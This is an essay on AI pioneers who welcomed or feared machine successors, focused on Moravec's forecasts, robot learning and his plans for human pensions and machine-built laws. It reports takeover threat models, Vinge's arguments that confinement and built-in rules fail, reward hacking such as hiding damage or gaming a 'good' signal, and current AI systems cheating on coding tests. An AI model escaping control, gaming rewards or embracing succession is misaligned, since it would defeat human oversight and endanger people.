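# AI pioneers who welcomed machine successors: Moravec, de Garis, Schmidhuber and Page compared with Richard Sutton

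## What does it mean to welcome a machine successor, and who did so first?

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) to take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence. Succession is the transfer of power and resources from humans to AI, whether or not humans survive. Someone who thinks succession is likely but dreads it is not a successionist.

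Since the 1980s several prominent figures in AI have leaned towards the successionist view. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute forecast that robots would learn like mammals within half a century. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", its offspring by culture instead of by genes. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains from evolving neural networks, favoured building machines vastly more intelligent than humans and expected a war over them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist best known for a neural network with a long-lasting memory, expects AI to spread through the galaxy. The opinion of Larry Page, co-founder of Google, is known mostly from other people's accounts of private conversations. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning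 and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that succession is inevitable and that he encourages people to think positively about it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions earn more of a numerical reward. For example, a small robot might reach a fork in a corridor with a charger at the end of the left branch. Its program keeps two estimates, one of the reward for going left and one for going right, and both start at 0. The robot tries left, finds the charger and receives a reward of 1. The program then moves the "left" estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward, to 0.1, and after another success to 0.19. Going right earns 0, so the "right" estimate stays at 0. Without being told where the charger is, the robot soon goes left nearly every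 time, occasionally trying the right branch in case someone has moved the charger. Sutton considers this kind of learning the foundation of intelligence in animals and people as well as in machines. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a human.

### Four claims and three outcomes

Talk of machines "taking over" usually bundles together four claims:

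- AI will surpass humans in intelligence.
- AI will take power from humans.
- Nobody can prevent this.
- This is good, or at least acceptable.

Only the judgement that machine succession is good or acceptable makes someone a successionist. The claims that machines will become more intelligent than people, that they will gain power, and that this is inevitable are forecasts, and each needs its own argument. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has no power over grandmasters. A forecaster who expects intelligence to lead to power needs a further premise, such as Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time. Someone can believe that AI would seize power if companies built it carelessly and still think governments could stop those companies. It is also possible to think succession is both inevitable and bad, which is how most people see death from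 old age.

Inevitability does give the argument some support, though. If nobody can prevent succession, resistance is wasted effort, and people can only decide which kind of succession to aim for and how to feel about it. Sutton moves from forecasting succession to welcoming it in roughly this way. Opponents therefore have good reason to attack the forecast, because if people could prevent succession, somebody would have to justify it.

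Welcoming a machine successor also means different things depending on what happens to humans. They might die out. They might live on without power, as pets, dependants or neighbours whom the machines leave alone. Or they might merge with machines, adding to their brains and bodies or replacing them piece by piece. Many people who would like a better memory would be horrified by extinction, so we can't infer approval of one outcome from approval of another. The outcomes can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman replaces her brain part by part until no living tissue remains. Some philosophers would say that she has survived, others that she has died and left a copy. If everyone did the same, these philosophers would disagree about whether humanity had merged with machines or gone extinct.

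### Butler's letter and Turing's broadcast

The forecast is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after settling in New Zealand. In late 1862, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he anonymously published a dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 he sent the newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

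Butler observes that machinery had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while plants and animals had hardly changed. He suggests that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People daily give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and self-regulation will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concludes that humans are making their own successors, and that it is only a question of time before machines hold real supremacy and humans become the inferior race. Man will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off than in his present wild state, because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

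Up to this point the letter reads like a welcome, but Butler then calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He adds that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, because his case for kindly machine rule includes the tongue-in-cheek remark that meat-eating has done far more for the happiness of the lower animals than against it. Taken literally, Butler forecasts succession, expects humans to live on under it, and rejects it. He later included the material in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as "The Book of the Machines", as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

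Alan Turing, the mathematician who set out the basic principles of computation, cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machines had started to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

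Turing's "therefore" leaves out a step. Immortality and good conversation are reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but he leaves his listeners to work out why cleverer machines would take control. He also doesn't say whether this would be good or bad. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists the passage as a sober forecast that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's tone, places more emphasis on his target, the intellectual who fears for his job. Turing does not welcome machine rule on either reading.

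### Good changes his mind

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, explained how machines might surpass people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

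Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." But he welcomed the machine as a servant. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out that condition. Without it, Good seems to be welcoming a machine successor, when in fact he expected AI to surpass humans and hoped that humans would stay in charge.

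Good had already raised this condition in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

By 1998 Good no longer believed that people would manage it. That year he wrote a biographical note for an award from a computing society. It was not read out at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained it from Good's assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and that "we are lemmings". At eighty-two he had come to accept all three forecasts, and he thought the result a catastrophe.

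### What Shannon was rooting for

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, often appears in lists of people who welcomed humanity's replacement. The evidence is a single line in which he wishes for a time when humans are to robots what dogs are to humans, "and I'm rooting for the machines", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*.

The quotation joins answers to two separate questions in the reprinted interview, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987). The first question was whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am not depressed by it," he answered. "I am rooting for machines." In this text, he was rooting for chess machines. His wife Betty remarked that some people get very angry when he says that. He added that he did not know whether machines would replace people, though within a century or so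 they might do almost everything better. Later, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, he said he could, very easily, and that he could also visualise a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". *Omni* magazine had printed the interview in a slightly different form, so an editor there may have joined the two answers.

Two years later he was firmer. When John Horgan, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, raised the subject of machines taking over, Shannon said he was not really worried: "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over." The argument is weak, since building a machine does not guarantee control of it. Shannon liked machines and thought they would surpass people, but he did not consistently forecast their rule and never said it would be good. His remark about dogs, made in passing about friendship, comes closest.

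### Vinge without a welcome, Minsky with one

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the most complete case before 2000 that the Singularity was inevitable, though he took no comfort in it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he gave the name "Singularity" to the moment when intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation, he reasoned, brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

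Vinge considered two ways of keeping control and rejected both. The first was to lock the machine up and study its answers. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to work would make it clearly inferior to a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model. Both arguments assume that the machine has a goal its makers do not share. Good tried to deny this with his idea of giving machines the aim of serving people, but Vinge dismissed it, writing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

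He thought humanity might become physically extinct, or that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components inside larger ones, which he found possibly more frightening. The best outcome he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors, with kind treatment for anyone who declined. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lives for ever has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have in the end with the person it started as. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

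Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of AI research, had come to welcome machine successors by 1994. He answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children" (Minsky, 1994). As far back as the late 1960s, *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on thinking computers, had quoted him as saying that the world would not be the same once machine intelligence crossed a certain threshold.

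Minsky reached this conclusion by considering the limits of medicine. People were living longer on average, but the maximum human lifespan still seemed stuck near 115 years. The brain's capacity is limited too. Minsky cited a review of memory experiments by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who found that people learn and retain no more than about two bits of information per second. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would yield about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Doctors already replace worn-out organs, and he argued that engineers will in time replace parts of the brain as well, copying only as much of each part's function as the other parts depend on, until people have turned themselves into machines. The resulting minds could run a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does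 to us.

Minsky thought the question of whether machines will replace us was badly put, because it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". That answer works only for people who take part. He conceded that most would fear change while others would surely want to escape their present limits, and if only the others go ahead, the two groups will be divided in just that way. In his informal polls, at least three quarters of the audiences on whom he tried the article seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends could think of uses for many centuries. The polls were about long life rather than machine rule, and Minsky didn't report how many people he asked, but they suggest that his enthusiasm was a minority view among non-scientists.

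Side by side, the forerunners agree far more about what will happen than about whether to be glad of it.

| | AI will surpass humans | AI will take power | Nobody can prevent it | It is good or acceptable | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Yes | Yes, "a question of time" | No | They live on, domesticated |
| Turing, 1951 | Probably | Yes, at some stage | Not argued | No verdict | Not stated |
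| Good, 1965 | Yes | Only if control fails | No | No; he wanted a docile machine | The machine saves them |
| Good in 1998, quoted by Barrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | They die out |
| Shannon, 1987, in Liversidge | Probably | Unsure; denied in 1989 | No | Not stated | Perhaps like dogs to robots |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is possible at all | No verdict | Any of the three outcomes |
| Minsky, 1994 | Yes | Yes, as "our children" | Not argued | Yes | They merge with machines |

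Six famous writers are a small sample, and they are famous partly for saying striking things. Some wider evidence suggests that the expectation had become ordinary among specialists. Vinge described a workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological material, and most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away. But people who attend such a workshop don't represent opinion in general, and they were discussing only whether machines could think, not whether they should rule.

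The only plain welcome in the table is Minsky's. He credited Moravec with the attitude he preferred, which was to see the machines as our "mind-children", and listed Moravec's book *Mind Children*, published six years earlier, as further reading.

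## Why did Moravec think machines would inherit human culture?

The "mind-children" that Minsky admired come from an argument about heredity. Moravec thought that people inherit some information through genes and the rest through culture, which passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) forecast that culture would one day continue without genes.

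### The genetic takeover

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, begins with DNA. About a billion bits of it direct the growth of a human body, and evolution selected those bits over at least three billion years as failures died out and the few successes were copied. Evolution also produced brains that can learn. Moravec called learning a faster kind of evolution, because it stores information in changeable connections between nerve cells and does not need a new body for every experiment. An animal that can learn dislikes a poisonous berry after one bad stomach ache, whereas a species that can't learn acquires that dislike only as the animals that like the berry die.

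Once animals could show one another what they had learned, and people could explain it, discoveries could survive the deaths of those who made them. Foresight then let people try out actions in their heads, and printing and computers sped up the exchange of knowledge. Moravec argued that by the 1980s people were rediscovering through culture, in years, techniques that had taken biological evolution millions of years to develop.

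Culture still depended on living people, but machines did more each year to maintain it. Moravec expected this dependence to end when machines could manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job", a change he called the new genetic takeover. He described a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Kirkus Reviews (1988) that in his book "the robots won't take over".

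The idea of a genetic takeover came from Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist. In his unusual theory of how life began, the first things to evolve were crystals of clay. A clay crystal grows in water and breaks, and each piece grows again. If the pieces copied the parent crystal's flaws, and some flaws helped a crystal grow or stay put, clay could evolve by natural selection. Some crystals might have come to make organic molecules that helped them grow, until those molecules could copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. Tyler, in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a web page that collects discussions of the theory, notes that Moravec devoted pages 3 and 4 of *Mind Children* to it. Moravec (1987), in *Human Culture*, a talk at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, had already compared the replacement of clay to a change he saw under way, in which DNA was being replaced.

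Tyler reports that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected the clay theory because nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental evidence for it, though he thought the basic principle of a takeover was sound. Moravec's argument doesn't depend on the clay theory, since culture might outgrow genes even if crystals never evolved, but without it he has no established precedent for such a takeover.

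DNA's takeover from clay would have been an awkward precedent anyway, because it is an example of replacement but not of inheritance. Richard Dawkins, discussing such a takeover in *The Selfish Gene*, supposed that DNA had completely destroyed the earlier replicators, since no trace of them remains. Moravec expected machines to keep human culture and replace only the bodies that carry it.

Moravec's account of the past is mostly uncontroversial. His forecast needs more support, because the speed of cultural evolution doesn't show that culture can survive without people. Flu viruses evolve far faster than humans do, but they still need humans or other animals to live in. Moravec's case therefore depends on whether machines can take over all three jobs (maintenance, reproduction and improvement). A machine that designs computer chips but needs human miners, builders and technicians to make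 them has not taken over all three.

To welcome this forecast, Moravec also needed machines to count as "us" in some sense. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued that our culture is already by far the larger part of us, measured by information content, and that it could exist on its own once there were fully intelligent robots. But the quantity of information is a strange measure of what matters about a person. A national library holds far more text than any of its readers could remember, yet in a fire we would still save the readers first. Someone who identifies with human knowledge and art may find the idea of machine heirs consoling, but someone who cares mostly about particular people has no reason to.

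### Counting instructions in the retina

Machines could maintain culture only if they could think about as well as people, so Moravec tried to work out when computers would be powerful enough. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does a job that roboticists also knew how to program. It picks out spots, lines and movement and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports about ten times a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. A computer doing the retina's work would therefore need to run at

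1,000,000 outputs × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

That was about the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between these ratios, which gave an estimate of ten trillion instructions per second for the brain, a million times the power of a typical desk computer in 1989. His chart of computer prices since the start of the century showed calculating power per dollar rising a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling about every two years. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take forty years, so a desk computer would match the brain's power around 2029.

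The compromise factor looks arbitrary, but even a large error in it would change the forecast date fairly little. Scaling up by the number of nerve cells would have given one trillion instructions per second, and scaling up by volume 100 trillion. At a thousandfold gain every twenty years, computers would cover that hundredfold difference in about thirteen years, provided that the growth continues.

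Moravec had got the date wrong before. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, he told the journalist Charles Platt that in the 1970s he had expected to match human abilities by the mid-1980s with an array of cheap microcomputers. In about 1978 he did a slightly more careful calculation, added twenty years and decided he would need a supercomputer. He later collected 100 data points on computer progress and made the comparison with the retina.

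Moravec kept revising his estimate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume alone, which raised the target tenfold to 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from about 1999, he reached the same round number by weight, since the brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry. The increase hardly moved the date, because by then he reckoned that computer power for a given price was doubling every year. He expected computers suitable for humanlike robots, at about $1,000 each, in the 2020s.

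Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so if Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

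The price forecast has held up well, though Moravec based it on the retina and a price chart. Grace (2015), in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, found prices in 2015 pretty consistent with Moravec's graph, which reaches human equivalence around 2020. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, at a list price of about $2,000, that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is loose because arithmetic operations and instructions are different units, as AI Impacts warns, and because the card reaches that speed only on work that it can split into many parallel pieces.

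Applying this calculation to minds means assuming that the rest of the brain resembles the retina and that somebody can write equally efficient programs for it. Moravec's figure allows each nerve cell only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that programs could reproduce what thousands of cells do together without copying each cell. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called scaling up from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

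In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's hardware paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the speed of the median researcher's computer sets the pace of AI progress. If so, he pointed out, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec (2003) conceded part of the point in *Robots, After All*. He wrote that research on mobile robots might have advanced sooner on supercomputers, but to no purpose, because supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour and the robot's computer would only have replaced a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour. In his view, cheap computers make robots profitable, and the earnings pay for better robots.

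### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the same order as animals did. *The Universal Robot* describes four generations of general-purpose robots that would run different programs for different chores, as personal computers do. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) gives each generation a decade and a computing speed. It lists 3 million MIPS for the human-level generation, which is probably a mistake, since each of the other generations is about thirty times as fast as the one before. The table uses the figures from his 1994 talk, which gives 30 million for that generation.

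| Generation and new ability | Expected | MIPS needed, 1994 estimate | MIPS needed, 1999 estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: does simple chores by fixed programs | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Many robots do one job, such as vacuuming; general household robots are rare |
| Second: learns from experience | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Robots learn, but mostly before they reach the customer |
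| Third: practises in simulation | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Engineers routinely train robots this way |
| Fourth: reasons | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Software without a body reasons well; robots lag behind |

Moravec was right about robots with a single job. He told the interviewer for frontwheeldrive's *Robots Rising* that specialised robots should be crawling around many homes by 2008, and by then robot vacuum cleaners were. He expected a robot that could do almost any simple chore by 2010 in the 1999 article, but perhaps by 2020 in the 2003 one, which also put robots that learn on the job up to thirty years away. His estimate of the computing power needed for the chore robot rose too, from 1,000 MIPS in 1993 to 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in the updated reprint, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). The computers he expected had arrived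 on time, so something else must have been holding the robots back.

Moravec's account of his own industry suggests that the problem was reliability. Customers sent back robots that had worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs. They wanted six months without a mistake. Even a robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 will fail every other day, on average, if it does fifty jobs a day. In 2003 Moravec co-founded Seegrid to make self-navigating carts and expected the first product in about a year. By late 2007 the company had sold its first dozen robots.

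The biggest surprise is that reasoning came so early. Moravec had expected it to come last, when the descendants of theorem-proving programs joined robots that could already see, move and imagine. By 2026 programs trained largely on human writing could write software and prove new theorems, while robots still struggled to do laundry. Moravec had observed that computers find reasoning much easier than perceiving and acting, so he might have predicted this. But he told Hanson that the pioneers of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of human thought. Most human intelligence, he argued, is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Today's language models use at least that much computing power and data, but they acquired much of their knowledge from text, whereas Moravec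 had expected robots to supply it through physical contact with the world.

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec set a fair test of his assumption about computing power. If it was wrong, robots would still lack some human or animal skill even after their computers matched the brain. Housework is now a candidate for such a skill, but it is too early to call the assumption refuted, since hardware this powerful has been cheap for only a few years and his timetable runs to 2040.

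### Learning from success and trouble

Moravec's second generation of robots had to adapt to homes their programmers had never seen. In *The Universal Robot* he imagined one chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. Its program offers several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right or left hand, and gives each a number, or weight, for how desirable it is. When the robot bangs its elbow, a "pain" program lowers the weights of the choices it has just made, so after enough bangs it switches hands. A "pleasure" program raises the weights of recent choices when the robot finishes a job efficiently or has well-charged batteries. Moravec later called these programs conditioning modules. An owner could train the robot by voice if one module treated the word "good" as success and another treated "bad" as trouble.

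*After Life* adds a way for the robot to anticipate trouble. Whenever the robot receives a signal of success or trouble, it records the time, the place, what it was doing and what was around it. Another program, the recogniser, compares the present situation with these records. If the situation resembles those that have often come before trouble, the recogniser issues a somewhat weaker trouble signal. The robot records that signal too, so it also begins to avoid the earlier steps that led to those situations. Moravec saw that if the warnings did not weaken enough as the chain of steps grew longer, they could build up into a crippling phobia, and signals of success into an equally crippling addiction.

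Temporal-difference learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, spreads trouble backwards in a similar way. It works like the robot's program at the fork in the corridor, except that each estimate covers all the reward still to come. After every step, the estimate for the situation just left moves a little way towards

reward received + discount × estimate for the new situation.

Suppose a robot keeps wandering from the kitchen to the hall to the top of the stairs, where it falls and receives a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate settles at −1 for the top of the stairs, −0.9 for the hall and −0.81 for the kitchen. The discount shrinks the penalty with each step back from the fall, just as Moravec's warnings weakened.

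The two methods correct mistakes differently. If someone puts a gate across the stairs, temporal-difference learning compares the predicted fall with the safe outcome and moves its estimates back towards zero. Moravec's recogniser responds only to situations that have often preceded trouble, which gives some protection against false alarms. But it stores its own warnings alongside real collisions, so the robot could count those warnings as further evidence of danger. Moravec didn't describe a step that compares a warning with what happened next.

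Because reinforcement learning has an explicit objective, researchers can prove that certain methods find the best behaviour under stated conditions. Moravec described a mechanism without defining the best behaviour, so his version is closer to a sketch of an animal than to a mathematical theory. None of the seven works he cited in *The Universal Robot* is about reinforcement learning, and psychologists had studied conditioning in animals long before anyone programmed it, so the similarity is not evidence that he borrowed from the field.

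Learning from collisions is slow, and Moravec remarked that a robot that is slow to learn about roads may be destroyed. His third generation of robots would therefore carry a simulator, a working model of the robot and its surroundings. A robot would cook a meal many times in simulation before cooking a real one, and its conditioning modules would respond to a simulated bang on the elbow exactly as they would to a real one. When idle, it could replay the day's events and try variations. Moravec thought that such a robot would be able "to remember, to imagine, and to dream". Researchers now call this kind of practice model-based reinforcement learning when the agent uses its own model of the world. Its weakness is that errors in the model can teach the robot the wrong behaviour, as when it practises on simulated stairs that are less steep than the real ones.

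### Would the mind children share human goals?

In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values" and could therefore count as children of our minds. His welcome depends heavily on those shared values, because machines that took over human knowledge but cared about nothing that people care about would be hard to regard as heirs.

Moravec had several reasons to expect robots to share human goals. They would start out as students of humanity, and he told Platt that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". People would also write the conditioning modules, which, according to his 1994 talk, define what a robot likes and dislikes. A module could issue a trouble signal whenever the robot's model of another being showed distress, which would condition the robot to be kind. For companies run entirely by machines, he proposed building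 in all of corporate law so that they would have no desire to cheat. Finally, he expected customers to buy robots devoted entirely to their interests and, if they liked them, to upgrade to more intelligent ones.

A student can learn what people want without coming to want it too, which is a problem for the argument from learning. Con artists, for example, understand their victims' hopes very well. Moravec told Platt that a third-generation robot might think it must be careful with a valuable object because its owner will be angry if it breaks the object. A robot that wants to avoid its owner's anger has a reason to be careful, but it has an equally good reason to hide the damage if it does break something.

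His kindness module has a similar flaw. The trouble signal comes from distress in the robot's model of a person, so the robot can avoid the signal by not causing distress or by not looking. Teaching by voice rewards a robot for hearing the word "good", and a clever robot might find easier ways to hear it than vacuuming. Better modules might fix these flaws, but somebody would have to find them first. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected the modules to interact with one another and with the robot's surroundings in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". He wanted manufacturers to test them in simulation because some would behave dangerously.

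Today's AI gives some support to both sides. Chatbots trained on human writing can discuss kindness, fairness and grief with some subtlety, so machines do pick up detailed knowledge of human values from human culture. But they pick up the motive to act on those values less reliably. Developers still catch AI systems cheating on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem.

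Moravec's robots would also differ from human children in inheriting only culture. A child learns manners and morals from its parents, but it is born with a brain much like theirs, already inclined to seek affection and to mind being left out. The robots' makers would have to supply substitutes for those inborn inclinations. Even a machine that faithfully shared all human goals might be a rival, because people want to win, to own things and to rule over others as well as to be kind.

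Machines that began with suitable goals might not keep them. *The Universal Robot* predicts that robots will make more and more of their own decisions and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own", which is hard to reconcile with its later description of machines that share our purposes. When Platt objected that the arrangement of laws and machine-run companies seemed fundamentally unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever does. On that view, engineers and lawmakers would have to work to make machines share human values, and they could fail.

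By 2000 Moravec distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. "Tame" ones would protect and support people for a while, given advance planning and diligent maintenance. "Wild" ones would be beyond human constraints, including the built-in laws and demanding customers that were supposed to keep machines friendly, and he thought the future belonged to them. He called intelligent machines mind children "built in our image and likeness", but only ancestry would still connect the wild ones to human values. Ancestry preserves only some things. People still get hungry, as their fish ancestors did, but they don't put the interests of fish first.

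## What did Moravec expect to happen to living people?

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared humanity to ageing parents, who benefit from their children's work for a while and then quietly fade away as the children seek their own fortunes. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, quotes the passage in translation. Moravec didn't expect people to depend on the goodwill of wild machines, at least at first. In the early 1990s he worked out what might happen to people before they faded away. *The Age of Robots* gives the fullest account, and his 1994 talk repeats most of it more briefly.

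### A pension from birth

Moravec first considered unemployment. He expected that as robots took over farming and manufacturing, people would make a living by serving and amusing one another, which works only if money keeps coming back from the robot industries. Suppose the people of a town have $1,000 between them and spend $100 a day on food from an automated farm. They can pay one another for haircuts, but the farm buys none, so after ten days it has all the money. In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy.

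The farm's owners would still have money, and everyone else could live by serving them, as tradesmen once served the gentry. Moravec thought voters would not accept this. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen shares in automated industries. He then described how the US government could use Social Security, taxing robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes". He saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when even their best efforts could not match the machines.

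Moravec expected most people to enjoy retirement. He argued that our ancestors could often live for several days on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking, so idleness suits us better than office work. His modern example was the Gulf states, whose citizens lived comfortably on oil money while foreigners did much of the work. Those foreign workers had no vote, and neither would the robots in Moravec's scenario.

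### Laws inside the machines

Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving, much as evolution produced worker ants. He expected people to use their votes mainly to protect their pensions. They would set the taxes and decide which laws went into the conditioning modules of machine-run companies. Those modules could be much simpler than the planning programs they steered, which might be far cleverer than any human. If an accident or a malicious person produced a rogue company, "police" clauses would make other companies withhold their services from it or use force. Antitrust clauses would split up any company that grew too large.

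The pension depends entirely on these laws built into the companies. Companies would compete fiercely for human customers, but that would not secure the pension, because the customers' money would come from taxes on the companies. They would pay $100 in tax and then hand over $100 worth of goods to get it back. As a group, they would be better off without the tax and the trade.

Voters might also have less control under this scheme than it seems. They couldn't set taxes as they liked, because companies would leave communities that taxed too heavily. Moravec expected companies to study their customers' minds in ever finer detail and steer them with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers would also vote on the laws governing the companies. A law could forbid political manipulation, but voters might not notice when they were being manipulated.

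Huxiu reports that in the 2026 interview, Moravec admitted a mistake that undermines the whole scheme. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that programmers write for particular functions. Neural networks instead learn their abilities from data, so people can't fully program them and are even less able to bind them. Developers can still train a network to follow rules, but they can't guarantee that it will obey. Moravec had lost his main safeguard for the pension, but he still thought that humans would have to make way for AI.

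### Leaving Earth

The built-in laws would bind companies but not people, which made human enhancement dangerous. Someone who kept replacing parts of their brain and body with better machinery could become a superintelligence that no built-in law restrained. Moravec thought a ban would drive such people underground and lead to ugly confrontations when the authorities found them, while complete freedom might let them trample the planet.

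Moravec proposed a compromise in which people could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits and stay on Earth. Anyone who wanted more would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and absolute freedom there. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind one copy, altered so that it preferred to stay.

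Moravec called these emigrants Exes. He also used the word for former companies, such as a research division on an asteroid whose parent firm on Earth has gone bankrupt. An Ex-company would start with its built-in laws, but they would rarely apply so far from people and taxes. It would also keep redesigning itself, with no voters to object.

The severance payment would buy a homestead among the Exes, some of whom would defend territory while others would trade inventions, merge or set off for the stars. Parasites would evolve from the component parts of larger beings. If an Ex failed to keep up, its neighbours would probably eat it and reuse its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of people who stayed on Earth too long before emigrating. He compared the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under attack from birds.

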